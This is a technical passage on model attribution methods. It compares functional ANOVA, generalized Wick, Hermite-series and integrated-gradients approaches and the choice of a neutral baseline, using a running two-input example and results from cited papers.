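The functional ANOVA decomposition, also named after Wassily Hoeffding, who published it in 1948, averages over a distribution where the anchored decomposition inserts a fixed value. (ANOVA stands for analysis of variance.) Suppose for now that X and Y have the means and variances of the running example, 1 and 1 and 4 and 3, but are independent. The average of X² is then 5 and the average of XY is 1, so

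f_0 = E[f(X, Y)] = 6
f_x = E[f(x, Y)] − 6 = x² + x − 6
f_y = E[f(X, y)] − 6 = y − 1
f_xy = f(x, y) − E[f(x, Y)] − E[f(X, y)] + 6 = (x − 1)(y − 1).

At the explained input, the output is 6 + 6 + 1 + 2 = 15, the sum of the mean, the main effects of x and y, and their interaction. With marginal draws, the single-input score of x is its main effect plus the interaction, 6 + 2 = 8, and the score of y is 1 + 2 = 3. For any model with independent inputs, the score of input i is the sum of all terms that contain it, because averaging over x_i leaves the terms without input i unchanged and makes the others zero. Splitting the interaction equally instead gives the Shapley values, 7 for x and 2 for y, which sum to the output minus the mean, 15 − 6 = 9.

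We can also get these terms by averaging the anchored decomposition over many anchors drawn from the baseline. For example, the anchored interaction is (x − b₁)(y − b₂), which averages to (x − 1)(y − 1) when b₁ and b₂ are independent.

Rabitz and Aliş (1999), in *General foundations of high-dimensional model representations*, present the two decompositions as members of one family that differ in the operation used to remove an input. Kuo, Sloan and colleagues (2009), in *On decompositions of multivariate functions*, give a general formula for the family. Let P_i be an operation that turns f into a function that no longer depends on x_i, either by fixing x_i or by averaging over it. We can always write f as P_i f plus the remainder f − P_i f. If we split f in this way for x, and then split both parts for y, we get four terms:

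P_x P_y f, (1 − P_x)P_y f, P_x(1 − P_y)f and (1 − P_x)(1 − P_y)f.

For two inputs x and y, the terms of the decomposition are the constant, the main effect of x, the main effect of y and the interaction. The score for a single input i is f − P_i f, where P_i is the operation that removes input i. This score is the sum of the terms containing the factor (1 − P_i). The formula requires the operations to commute, meaning that the order in which we remove inputs makes no difference.

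Kuo and colleagues also prove that the decomposition is minimal. If f can be written without any term that depends on all the inputs in some group, then the interactions of that group and of every larger group containing it are zero, whatever operations we chose. Changing the baseline within this family can therefore change the size of an interaction, but not introduce one into a model whose inputs act separately.

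With hundreds of inputs nobody can compute all 2^d terms, so the decomposition is useful only if most of them are negligible. Rabitz and Aliş argue that this holds for most physical systems. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) likewise find that main effects and pairs often capture most of the variance of a model's output on tabular data. But some simple functions are exceptions. Suppose a model returns 1 if ten inputs are all 1 and 0 otherwise, and each input is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. All 1,023 terms other than the constant then have the same variance, so the ten main effects and 45 pairs together account for only about 5 percent of the total.

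### Where independence matters

When the inputs are independent, every term except the constant has mean zero, and any two terms are uncorrelated. For example, f_x and f_xy are uncorrelated because their product averages to zero. When X is fixed, f_x is constant, and f_xy averages to zero over Y because Y has the same distribution whatever X is. The product therefore averages to zero at each value of X, and so it averages to zero overall.

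When the terms are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the output. In the example, the main effect of x has a variance of 68, the main effect of y has 3 and the interaction has 12, for a total of 83. So x alone accounts for 82 percent of the variance.

In the actual data, X and Y have a covariance of 3, so the variances of the terms no longer add up to the variance of the output. Evaluated on the data, the same terms have variances of 68, 3 and 21, which sum to 92, while the output has a variance of 158. The other 66 comes from correlations between the terms, and there is no obvious way to assign it to the inputs.

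Replacing E[f(x, Y)] with a conditional average, the average of f over cases in which X = x, does not repair this, because it can give an unused input a main effect. Take a model that returns x and ignores y. Because X and Y are correlated, the average output changes with y, so y gets a main effect of y − 1. The interaction is then −(y − 1), which cancels that main effect. At y = 2 the unused input has a main effect of 1 and an interaction of −1. Conditional averages are outside the family that Kuo and colleagues describe, since removing x and then y gives a different result from removing y and then x, and minimality no longer holds.

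Giles Hooker proposed a better fix in 2007, building on work by Charles Stone. As Ferrere and colleagues describe it, the interaction term for a group of inputs must be uncorrelated with every function of fewer inputs from that group. This condition, called hierarchical orthogonality, applies only between a group and its own subgroups, so the main effects of two different inputs may still be correlated.

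For the running example we can solve this by hand. Write u = x − 1 and v = y − 1. The product uv is partly predictable from u alone and partly from v alone, because u and v usually have the same sign. Removing the predictable parts leaves

f_xy = uv − (3/7)u² − (4/7)v² + 3/7,

and the removed parts go to the main effects:

f_x = 3u + (10/7)u² − 40/7
f_y = v + (4/7)v² − 12/7.

The constant is 9, the average output on the data. At the explained input, the terms sum to 9 + 6 − 1/7 + 1/7 = 15.

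The interaction now has a variance of 0.4, compared with 12 for independent inputs. When x and y move together almost perfectly, their product is hard to distinguish from a mixture of their squares. The main effects have variances of 101.3 and 8.9, and a further 47.4 comes from the correlation between them. Hooker's condition therefore separates interactions from main effects, but it doesn't determine how to divide the variance between two correlated inputs.

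The sum of the terms that contain x also no longer equals a single-input score. The sum is 6.14, while the score is 8 with marginal draws and 6 with conditional draws. Conditional averaging removes the interaction but leaves the part of x's main effect that y predicts, which is 1/7 at y = 2. Subtracting this part from the sum gives the conditional score, 6.14 − 0.14 = 6.

The decomposition is unique only if dependence between the inputs is limited. If a loan application lists both monthly and annual income, a main effect of income could belong to either field. Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023) prove in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* that two conditions are enough for a unique decomposition. The first rules out cases like the loan application, in which one group of inputs determines another. The second limits how strongly functions of different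 groups can correlate. With two inputs, the correlation between any function of X and any function of Y must stay below some limit smaller than 1. For jointly normal inputs, the highest such correlation is the ordinary correlation between X and Y, about 0.87 here, so the example meets this condition.

*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) describes computing the terms for a real model with dependent inputs as an open problem with no closed formulas, and estimates the terms with tree ensembles. Ferrere and colleagues come closer to a formula by multiplying Legendre polynomials of the inputs in a group and dividing by the probability density of that group. When we average such a function times any function of fewer of those inputs, the density cancels and the polynomials integrate to zero, so hierarchical orthogonality holds. They still have to estimate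 the coefficients from data. Their proof requires inputs with a bounded range and a density that never gets close to zero, which excludes normal distributions and data with impossible combinations of values.

### The generalized Wick decomposition

MacLeod and colleagues take another approach to dependent baselines. They keep main effects based on marginal draws but adjust the constant and the interactions so that every term has mean zero under the actual joint distribution. They do not require the terms to be uncorrelated.

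For two inputs the decomposition uses five quantities:

| Quantity | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| f(x, y), the actual output | 15 |
| Average with x kept and y redrawn | 12 |
| Average with y kept and x redrawn | 7 |
| Average with both redrawn independently, I | 6 |
| Average with both redrawn jointly, J | 9 |

The constant is J, or 9. The main effects are 12 − I = 6 for x and 7 − I = 1 for y. The interaction, which they call the generalized Wick product, is whatever is left:

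15 − 12 − 7 + 2I − J = −1.

The terms sum to 9 + 6 + 1 − 1 = 15. The constant is 3 higher than in functional ANOVA for independent inputs, and the interaction is 3 lower. This difference of 3 is J − I, the extra average output from drawing the inputs together instead of separately. MacLeod and colleagues call it the generalized covariance, because it is the ordinary covariance when f is the product of its inputs. Here the x² term has the same average either way, so J − I is the covariance of X and Y.

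We can check the zero-mean property by averaging each part of the interaction over the joint distribution. The actual output averages to J. The average with x kept and y redrawn depends only on x, so averaging over X gives I, and the same holds with the inputs exchanged. The total is

J − I − I + 2I − J = 0.

Each main effect averages to I − I = 0. The proof does not assume independence, and MacLeod and colleagues extend it by induction to any number of inputs.

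The terms can be correlated even though each has mean zero. In the example, the interaction is uv − 3 and the main effect of x is u² + 3u − 4. Both have mean zero on the data, but their covariance is 24 and their correlation is about 0.64. The decomposition therefore cannot split the output's variance into separate shares.

It also changes how the single-input score relates to the terms. The score of x with marginal draws is 8, but the terms that contain x sum to 6 − 1 = 5. The missing 3 is the generalized covariance, which is now in the constant. Anyone who computes the interaction this way has to add the covariance back to recover the score.

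With more inputs, each term keeps the actual values of its own group and redraws all the others jointly. The main effect of one input among three keeps the dependence between the other two but ignores their dependence on the first. The average output splits into one term for each way of dividing the inputs into blocks, with the inputs in each block drawn jointly. Two inputs can be divided in 2 ways, three in 5, four in 15 and ten in 115,975. MacLeod and colleagues therefore say that their sample code is probably too slow for high orders, but that pairs are easy to compute.

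They want to use interactions to detect unusual behavior. If a model's attributions on new data differ a little from those on well-supervised data, it is hard to know whether to worry, but an interaction that never occurred before would be a qualitative change. They also reinterpret an earlier experiment on a language model in which some components copy a name into the answer and backup components do so only when the first ones fail. They describe the result as a large generalized covariance between the inputs to the two sets of components. They note that the comparison is loose because the experimenters resampled one set and knocked out the other.

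### Five splits of the same output

Another natural choice for dependent inputs is to compute the anchored decomposition for anchors drawn from the data, with x and y taken from the same case, and average the terms. Mase and colleagues call using every training case as an anchor very reasonable for Shapley values. In the example, averaging gives a constant of J = 9, main effects of 12 − 9 = 3 and 7 − 9 = −2, and an interaction of 15 − 12 − 7 + 9 = 5.

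| Decomposition | Constant | x alone | y alone | Interaction | Sum of terms with x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional ANOVA, independent inputs | 6 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Average over anchors from the data | 9 | 3 | −2 | 5 | 8 |
| Generalized Wick | 9 | 6 | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| Conditional averages | 9 | 7.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 6 |
| Hierarchical orthogonality | 9 | 6 | −0.14 | 0.14 | 6.14 |

All five rows sum to 15, but the interaction ranges from −1.5 to 5, so even its sign depends on the decomposition. A statement such as "x and y interact positively on this input" therefore means little without the name of the decomposition. The single-input score requires only a choice of Q for one input.

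The first two rows are the natural choice for breaking down a score computed with marginal draws, because their terms add up to that score. The second row uses the real average output as its constant, but its main effects don't average zero on the data (both average −3 here). The generalized Wick terms suit monitoring better, where it helps if each term averages zero on ordinary cases. Whether resampling should respect the dependence between inputs at all is a separate dispute.

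### Gaussian baselines

If the baseline is normal, we can use ordinary Wick products, which MacLeod and colleagues define for products of inputs, to build a series that looks much like a Taylor expansion but uses the whole distribution. For two inputs with mean zero, the Wick product is x₁x₂ − E[X₁X₂]. If both are the same standard normal variable, it becomes x² − 1. For three copies it is x³ − 3x. These are the Hermite polynomials He_2 and He_3; the first is He_1(t) = t, and the fourth is He_4(t) = t⁴ − 6t² + 3. Under a standard normal distribution, these polynomials all have mean zero and are uncorrelated with each other.

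Let Q be normal with mean m and standard deviation s, and let t = (x_i − m)/s. Then

A_i = Σ_k (s^k/k!) · E_Q[∂_i^k f(z, x_-i)] · He_k(t),

where k runs from 1 upward. In a Taylor expansion at m, the coefficient contains the k-th derivative at that one point and the polynomial is the power t^k. Here the derivative is averaged over the baseline and a Hermite polynomial replaces the power. The term for k = 0 is the average output, which the score subtracts.

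In the running example with marginal draws, the slope in x is 2z + 2, which averages to 4. Since s = 2 and t = 1, the first term is 2·4·1 = 8. The second term has a factor of t² − 1, which is 0, so the score is 8. With conditional draws, m = 2 and s = 1, the average slope is 6 and t is again 1, so the score is 6. In both cases the first term alone gives the score, whereas the Taylor expansion at x gave the scores as 16 − 8 and 8 − 2. The agreement is exact because x happens to be one standard deviation above the mean for both baselines in this example.

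We can estimate the coefficients from outputs alone, without computing derivatives. Integration by parts shows that for a standard normal baseline, the average k-th derivative equals the average of f(z)·He_k(z). If the average of f² is finite, the series exists and converges in mean square, meaning that the average squared error over the baseline goes to zero as we add terms. The sigmoid function has a convergent Hermite series because its output is bounded, although its averaged Taylor series diverges under a normal baseline. The error can still be large at extreme inputs, since they contribute almost nothing to the average.

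Correlated normal inputs keep part of this structure. In the example we can write

f = 9 + (3u + v) + [(u² − 4) + (uv − 3)].

The linear part has a variance of 57 and the quadratic part has 101, which sum to the full 158 because terms of different degree are uncorrelated, even though the inputs are correlated. This splits the variance exactly by degree but not by input, since u and v are correlated with each other, and so are u² − 4 and uv − 3.

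### The ReLU again

For max(0, x) with a standard normal baseline, the exact score at x = 2 is 1.60, while the Taylor series at that point gave 2.00. The Hermite series has these terms:

| Degree k | Coefficient of He_k | Term at x = 2 | Score so far | Share of output variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 73.3% |
| 2 | 0.199 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 23.3% |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.60 | 0% |
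| 4 | −0.017 | 0.08 | 1.68 | 1.9% |
| 6 | 0.002 | −0.02 | 1.66 | 0.6% |

The constant, 0.399, is the average output. The first coefficient is 0.5 because the slope is 1 for half of the draws and 0 for the other half. The second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where the slope jumps by 1. The average second derivative is therefore the height of the normal density at zero, 0.399, and dividing by 2! gives 0.199.

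Two terms account for 96.7 percent of the variance. They also give the score at x = 2 to two decimals, but this is luck, since adding the fourth-degree term makes the result worse. The kink slows convergence, and at a particular input the sum can oscillate for a while before it settles.

Averaging over a distribution also recovers interactions that an expansion at a single point can miss. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), the Taylor expansion gave x₂ a score of 0. With independent standard normal inputs, the averaged mixed derivative is about 0.28, the density of x₁ − x₂ at zero. Functional ANOVA with the same baseline distribution gives main effects of 0.48 for x₁ and 0.56 for x₂, and an interaction of 0.52. Adding the interaction to each main effect gives scores of 1.00 for x₁ and 1.08 for x₂.

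Averaging also smooths the low-order terms. The function min(x, y) has a kink where x = y, but the average of min(x, Y) over Y is a smooth curve in x, because the kink is in a different place for each draw. The kink remains only in the interaction. Griebel, Kuo and Sloan (2010) show that this smoothing is typical of functions with kinks. A main effect of a ReLU network can therefore be smooth even though the network is piecewise linear, if the other inputs vary enough. The single-input score isn't smoothed this way, because it keeps the other inputs at their actual values and the kink in x_i stays where it is.

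### SmoothTaylor

SmoothTaylor also averages derivatives over many points, but it measures something else. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, start from the first-order Taylor approximation of f(x) around another point z. Since it is unclear which z to choose, they draw many and average:

SmoothTaylor_i = average of (x_i − z_i) ∂_i f(z).

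In the paper's experiments, z is x plus normal noise, with 100 to 200 draws per image. The paper presents the method as a way to avoid choosing a fixed baseline and as a link between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages attributions over noisy copies of the input.

The formula resembles the first Hermite term, which is (x_i − m) times the average slope. But in SmoothTaylor the distance is inside the average, and the distance and the slope can be correlated. For normal draws with mean m and variance s², integration by parts gives

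SmoothTaylor_i = (x_i − m)·(average slope) − s²·(average second derivative).

In the running example, if we draw only x from its marginal distribution, this is 2·4 − 4·2 = 0, whereas the first Hermite term and the score are both 8.

Goh and colleagues center the noise on x, so the slope drops out and only the curvature term remains. Expected gradients has the same problem with such a baseline. In their derivation, Goh and colleagues assume that f(z) is close to f(x) and cancel the two, but the attributions are supposed to sum to the difference between them, so the total must be close to zero.

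Even so, they report that on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and two classifiers, SmoothTaylor with noise tuned to each image produced less noisy maps than integrated gradients and identified the important regions better. To test the second result, they ranked regions by the absolute size of the attributions and measured how far the output fell when random pixels replaced the top regions.

Curvature may be large where a network responds strongly. Sampling error could also contribute. For a linear model with 150 draws and a noise level of 0.5, each input's attribution is random, with mean zero and a standard deviation of about 0.04 times the size of its weight, so inputs with larger weights still tend to rank higher after taking absolute values. If sampling error accounts for much of the result, more draws would weaken the map instead of improving it. In any case, the sign of a SmoothTaylor attribution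 doesn't show whether the input raised or lowered the output.

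## The case for a neutral reference

The expansions and decompositions above work with any baseline, so they give no reason to prefer one. Many researchers think the baseline should represent the absence of information. An attribution then explains how the actual input moved the model away from an uninformed starting point, which they call neutral. But they have defined neutral in at least four ways: as a blank input, an output of zero, an output that is as uncertain as possible, and the average prediction.

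The choice among these definitions can change even the sign of the attributions' sum. Suppose 1 percent of patients have a disease and a model gives one patient a 10 percent risk. If neutral means an output of zero, the attributions must sum to +0.10. If it means the average prediction, they must sum to +0.09. If it means maximum uncertainty, which is a probability of 0.5 for two classes, they must sum to −0.40, and the patient's symptoms count on balance as evidence against the disease.

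### Blank inputs

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that most networks have a natural baseline where the prediction is neutral. They use a black image for object recognition and an embedding of zeros for text. They say the output at such a baseline is usually close to zero, so the attributions sum to nearly the whole output and a reader can ignore the baseline when interpreting them.

With 1,000 equally common classes, the average probability of a class is 0.001, so an output near zero is also near the average. But how close they are depends on the scale. One in a million and one in a thousand differ by less than 0.001 as probabilities, but by about 10 in base-2 log-odds.

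A blank value can also have a meaning. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, give the example of a medical model that uses blood sugar. A level of zero would be fatal, so it is a strange way to represent an unknown level. If a patient did have a level of zero, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero would give blood sugar no importance, because its value would equal the baseline.

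In the black-image problem, an input that equals its baseline value receives zero attribution, whatever its role in the model. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale get no attribution, and any other constant-color baseline gives none to parts of that color. The single-input score has the same problem, since replacing a value with itself doesn't change the output. In the running example, if x is 1 instead of 3 and y is still 2, fixing the baseline at 1 gives x a score of 0, although the slope in x is 4 and marginal draws give a score of 3 − 7 = −4.

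Sturmfels and colleagues point out that the zero follows from the definition of a baseline. If black means missing, a black pixel is missing and should get no credit. But black is also a color. A fixed blank is easier to defend when the blank value has no other use, as with a padding token, though a network may never have encountered a padding token in the middle of a sentence.

Replacing each pixel with the value farthest from it, so that black becomes white, avoids the zeros. But this baseline depends on x_i, so it contains much information about the original image. Drawing from a distribution is a better way to avoid the zeros, since few if any draws equal the actual value.

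### One axis or the diagonal

A fixed baseline b enters the single-input score and integrated gradients differently. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the single-input score is

A_i = ∫ ∂_i f(t, x_-i) dt, with t running from b_i to x_i.

Replacing only input i with its baseline value adds up the output's slope in that input along one axis, while all other inputs keep their actual values. Integrated gradients adds up the same slope along the diagonal from the baseline b to the actual input x, where all inputs change together.

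In the running example with b = (1, 1), the slope in x is 2x + y. Along the axis for x, y stays at 2, so x gets the integral of 2t + 2 from 1 to 3, which is 12. On the diagonal, the slope is 3 + 5α at a fraction α of the way from b to the input. Its average is 5.5, and x changes by 2, so x gets 11. The slope in y is x, which stays at 3 along the axis for y and averages 2 along the diagonal. Since y changes by 1, it gets 3 along the axis and 2 along the diagonal.

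Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, draw this as a rectangle with the baseline at one corner and the input at the opposite corner. We can reach the input along the edges in two ways, or go straight across:

| Route from (1, 1) to (3, 2) | x | y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change x, then y | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Change y, then x | 12 | 1 | 13 |
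| Straight line | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| Single-input scores | 12 | 3 | 15 |

The scores along each route add up to 13, the change in output. The single-input scores come from the last edge of each edge route. Those two edges belong to different routes, so their total isn't 13. The Shapley value averages the two edge routes, and it matches the diagonal route here because the interaction is a simple product.

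Feng and colleagues trained ReLU networks on 10,000 simulated cases with various interactions and found that the Shapley value and integrated gradients did not differ much more for the trained networks than for the true functions. They recommend the Shapley value because it also works for tree models, which have no useful derivatives.

Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight path from the baseline to the input because it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. But this path passes through blends of the baseline and the input, such as a photograph at half brightness, and the attribution depends on the model's gradients at those blends. The single-input score changes only one input, so each score uses only one coordinate of the baseline.

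That difference matters when neutral is defined by the output, because such a definition only makes sense for a complete input. If we replaced each coordinate in turn with a value that brought the output to the neutral level f_0, every coordinate would get the same score, f(x) − f_0. To use such a definition with the single-input score, we have to find complete inputs with a neutral output and copy one coordinate from them.

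### An output of zero

Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Nonlinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, look for a root point, a point where the function being explained equals zero. A first-order Taylor expansion around a root has no constant term, so it divides the whole output among the inputs, apart from the approximation error. The method works backward through the network from the output. At each unit, it chooses a root in the space of that unit's inputs, expands around it and passes each input's share to the layer below.

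A ReLU unit that computes max(0, 2p + q − 1) outputs 3 when p = 1 and q = 2. Its roots include every point on the line 2p + q = 1, and the nearest is (−0.2, 1.4). An expansion there, with the active side's slopes of 2 and 1, gives p a share of 2·1.2 = 2.4 and q a share of 0.6. If the inputs cannot be negative, the method instead shrinks both by the same factor until the output reaches zero, at (0.25, 0.5), and each gets 1.5. Both splits sum to exactly 3, so we cannot use exactness to choose between them.

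Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of the Deep Taylor Decomposition*, proved that this freedom undermines the theory. If the roots stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the method reduces to gradient times input. If the roots may move with the input, a suitable choice of roots can justify any attribution. The expansion also requires the roots to lie in the same linear region of the network as the input, but they found that the roots used in practice do not.

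The running example has the same ambiguity, even though it has no layers. Its output, x² + xy, is zero wherever x = 0 or y = −x. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) gave 12 to x and 3 to y. It gives 15 and 0 from (0, 2), the root nearest the explained input, and 10.6 and 4.4 from (0.5, −0.5).

Zero is also an arbitrary level for many outputs. A classifier turns its raw scores, called logits, into probabilities with the softmax function, and adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities. But it changes which inputs have a logit of zero, so two classifiers that always make identical predictions can have different roots.

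### An output that is as uncertain as possible

Defining a neutral baseline by the network's output probabilities avoids that problem. In *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, Tan (2022) argues that earlier work offered no way to measure how well a baseline represents missing information, and proposes entropy as the measure. Entropy measures the uncertainty of a distribution and is highest when all classes are equally probable.

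Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, go further and specify no baseline input. They plan the shortest route from the image's predicted probabilities to equal probabilities under the Fisher–Rao metric, a standard measure of distance between distributions. Taking the square root of each probability places every distribution on a sphere, where the shortest route is an arc of a great circle. They divide this route into steps and, starting from the image being explained, change the image a little at each step so that its prediction follows the route. They then compute the attributions by adding up the model's gradients along the resulting sequence of images.

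FRInGe was tested against ten other methods on six ImageNet classifiers. One measure was whether attributions build up in step with the model's confidence as parts of the image reappear. FRInGe had the highest average on this measure for five of the six classifiers. On ResNet-18, it scored 0.60 and ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.44. A method based on blurring did better on measures that depend mainly on how the pixels rank, perhaps because the test itself blurs the image. FRInGe took 44 to 319 seconds per image, 5 to 22 times as long as integrated gradients with 300 steps.

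The images at the end of the route often do not produce the neutral output. For ResNet-50, the average distance from equal probabilities corresponds to a prediction about as uncertain as an even choice among 88 classes instead of 1,000. That figure is for a version without a limit on how far the image may move per step, and Martino and Tschiatschek report that the limit they normally use tends to increase the mismatch. The attributions explain the change between the original image and whatever endpoint the route reached. With the limit in place, their sum was off by 42 percent on average for ResNet-50, because a small number of steps approximates the integral poorly.

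Requiring equal probabilities also doesn't determine the endpoint, since many images produce them. FRInGe chooses among these images by starting from the image being explained and favoring smooth changes. Martino and Tschiatschek found that the smoothing improved most of their measures and removed speckled patterns from the route. Smoothness is a sensible assumption about images, but it doesn't follow from the idea of an uninformative output. Because every route starts at the image being explained, the endpoint may still contain much of the information that a baseline should remove.

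Equal probabilities are a questionable starting point when some classes are much more common than others. A doctor who knows only how common a disease is would not put a patient's risk at 50 percent.

### The average prediction

In the working paper *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, Hentschel (2026) takes the average as neutral. He defines the neutral prediction f_0 as the best constant guess for someone with no information about the case. This is the mean outcome for regression and the frequency of each class for classification. The attribution should then explain why the model predicts f(x) instead of f_0.

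The mean input may not be a neutral baseline, because its output can differ from the average prediction. In the running example, the mean input is (1, 1) and f(1, 1) = 2, while the average prediction is 9. The gap of 7 is the variance of X (4), from the x² term, plus the covariance (3), from the product term. For a linear model the gap is always zero. Here, integrated gradients from the mean input gives attributions that sum to 15 − 2 = 13, instead of the 15 − 9 = 6 that separates the prediction from the average.

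Hentschel replaces the mean input with the distribution of real cases whose prediction is neutral. In the example these lie on the curve x² + xy = 9, or y = 9/x − x. He calls the average of integrated gradients over this distribution Canonical Integrated Gradients. With continuous predictions, almost no case lies exactly on the curve, so he estimates the average in four steps:

1. Compute f_0 and, for each training case, the gap r between its prediction and f_0.
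2. Give each case a weight proportional to exp(−½(r/τ)²), which shrinks as the gap grows. The bandwidth τ is a low quantile of the absolute gaps, such as the fifth percentile.
3. Change the weights as little as possible so that the weighted average prediction is exactly f_0 and no weight is negative.
4. Compute integrated gradients from each weighted case to the explained input, and average the results with these weights.

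Suppose there are three cases with gaps of −1, 0 and 2, and τ = 1. The second step gives weights of about 0.35, 0.57 and 0.08, and an average gap of −0.19. The third step changes the weights to 0.26, 0.61 and 0.13, which brings the average gap to zero. If all predictions lie on the same side of f_0, no set of weights can make the average gap zero. Hentschel treats this as a sign that the model is badly calibrated or the data have shifted.

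The method needs no model of how the inputs are distributed, because it only compares predictions. In regression, each prediction is a single number, however many inputs there are. A classifier with ten classes has nine independent logit differences, so fewer cases are close to neutral in all nine, and the weights have to spread more widely.

### Hentschel's three tests

The synthetic test uses the model (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables. The average prediction is 2, but the prediction at the mean input is 1. Hentschel averaged the attributions over a million simulated cases. With the mean input as the baseline, the averages were 1.00 for x₁ and 0.00 for x₂, so the attributions summed to 1 too much on average. With all the data as the reference (expected gradients), both averages were zero. With the neutral cases as the reference, they were +0.44 for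 x₁ and −0.44 for x₂.

The averages of ±0.44 arise because x₂ tends to be above its mean in cases with a neutral prediction. Hentschel regards this as real structure in how the model departs from neutrality. But it also means that when x₂ is 0, its exact average, it gets an attribution of −0.44 in a model where its effect is separate and linear. Someone who expects an average value of such an input to get an attribution of zero will prefer to use all the data as the baseline.

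The neutral reference needs fewer baselines in this test. The attributions vary less from one neutral case to another, and expected gradients needs nearly four times as many baselines for the same precision. On the two real datasets, the more realistic references agreed closely on average and less closely on single cases:

| Comparison with neutral cases | Digits | House prices |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of average importance, all data | 0.989 | 0.996 |
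| Correlation of average importance, mean input | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| Correlation of average importance, black image | 0.754 | – |
| Cases with a different most important input | 41–45% | 17–20% |

The last row compares the neutral cases with the mean input and with all the data. The digits are 8-by-8 images, and Hentschel explained 540 of them with a network that was 98 percent accurate. For a typical image, about four of the five most important pixels were the same whether the reference was the neutral cases, the mean image or the full data, but only two or three were the same when the neutral cases were compared with the black image. So a user can choose any of the realistic references to learn which pixels matter in general, but the choice matters when explaining a particular image.

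The housing model predicts log sale prices in Ames, Iowa. It predicts 11.948 at the mean input, while the neutral level is 12.014, so the predicted price of a house with average features is about 6 percent below neutral. Explaining 1,000 houses took 1.5 seconds with 123 neutral baselines and 18.7 seconds with 1,000 baselines from the full data. Much of the time saved comes from using fewer baselines.

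### The same total in different shares

Completeness holds for each baseline that integrated gradients uses, so it also holds on average. With a baseline distribution Q over complete inputs, the attributions sum to f(x) − E_Q[f]. As Hentschel points out, every Q with an average prediction of f_0 therefore divides the same total. But the share of each input depends on everything else about Q. In the running example, integrated gradients with different neutral references gives:

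| Reference | Average prediction | x | y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 8) | 9 | 18 | −12 | 6 |
| (2, 2.5) | 9 | 7.25 | −1.25 | 6 |
| (3, 0) | 9 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Neutral cases, weighted as in the data | 9 | 5.54 | 0.46 | 6 |
| All the data | 9 | 5.50 | 0.50 | 6 |

With (3, 0) as the baseline, x gets zero attribution because it equals its baseline value, so a neutral output doesn't prevent the black-image problem. We can dismiss (1, 8) as unrealistic because its y value is eight standard deviations from what the data would predict at x = 1. But (2, 2.5) is an ordinary case, and it still gives y a negative attribution, while the neutral cases as a group give y a positive one.

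Averaging the neutral inputs into a single point doesn't work either. About 77 percent of the neutral cases lie near (2.2, 2.0) and the rest near (−2.3, −1.7). Their mean is (1.16, 1.12), where the prediction is 2.6. Hentschel therefore averages the attributions instead of the inputs.

*A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026), a companion working paper, uses the synthetic model to argue against using a single neutral point as the baseline. A neutral point at about (1.62, 1.62) gives average attributions of 1.68 and −1.62, whereas 101 neutral cases give 0.62 and −0.56. However, the neutral point nearest to the mean input, at about (−0.37, 0.13), gives only 0.13 and −0.13. The comparison is therefore better evidence that attributions vary with the choice of neutral point than that any single point must exaggerate them.

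The companion paper also stresses that its reference sample, unlike a random sample of the data, is the same every time. This makes the result reproducible, but not exact. For this model, the average x₂ among neutral cases is 0.45, so an attribution of −0.56 from a sample of 101 cases is off by about 0.1. We would expect an error of that size from so few cases. Hentschel acknowledges that the uncertainty from the training sample remains.

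### Letting the question choose

The output-based definitions all specify an output level, which isn't enough to determine a baseline. Many inputs produce an output of zero, equal probabilities or the average prediction, and infinitely many input distributions give such an output on average. Choosing among them requires a criterion besides neutrality.

Hentschel replies that the choice of reference should depend on the question. If we ask why the prediction differs from the neutral one, the relevant comparison is with realistic cases for which the model's prediction is neutral. To explain why a bank rejected a loan application instead of accepting it, he would compare it with accepted applications. To explain why a newborn girl's predicted adult height differs from that of other girls, he would compare her only with girls.

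Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, apply similar reasoning to microscope slides of tissue. Their classifier divides each slide into patches, represents each patch as a list of numbers, and predicts whether the slide contains a tumor. They rejected the usual baselines because a list of zeros may have an unintended meaning to the network, the mean of the dataset leans toward the more common class, and a random patch may come from the same class as the slide. To explain a tumor slide, they instead use patches from slides without tumors.

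This fits the question a pathologist would ask, which is how this slide differs from healthy tissue. The model should be confident that the reference shows no tumor, so the reference is deliberately not neutral. The method also attributes the squared distance between the two slides' logits, so a positive value means that a patch moved the output away from the reference, but not necessarily toward a tumor. Vu and colleagues test their maps by starting from patches of the opposite class and adding the slide's own patches in order of importance. This test may favor the method because both use the same kind of reference.

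Choosing the baseline to suit the question is a good answer to the demand for one correct baseline, but it can still leave more than one option. Suppose that a bank accepts applications that score above 0.5, that accepted applications average 0.8, and that a rejected applicant scored 0.4. The attributions must account for a shortfall of 0.4 if the baseline is all accepted applications, but only about 0.1 if it is those that barely passed. Both comparisons explain why the bank rejected the application, but the second is probably more useful to an applicant who wants to try again.

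Even Hentschel's own question, why the prediction is f(x) and not f_0, can be answered using either all the data or only the neutral cases as the baseline, since both have an average prediction of f_0. He prefers the neutral cases because each one is individually neutral, which is reasonable, but his question doesn't require it. The choice hardly matters in the running example, but it shifts every attribution by 0.44 in his synthetic test.

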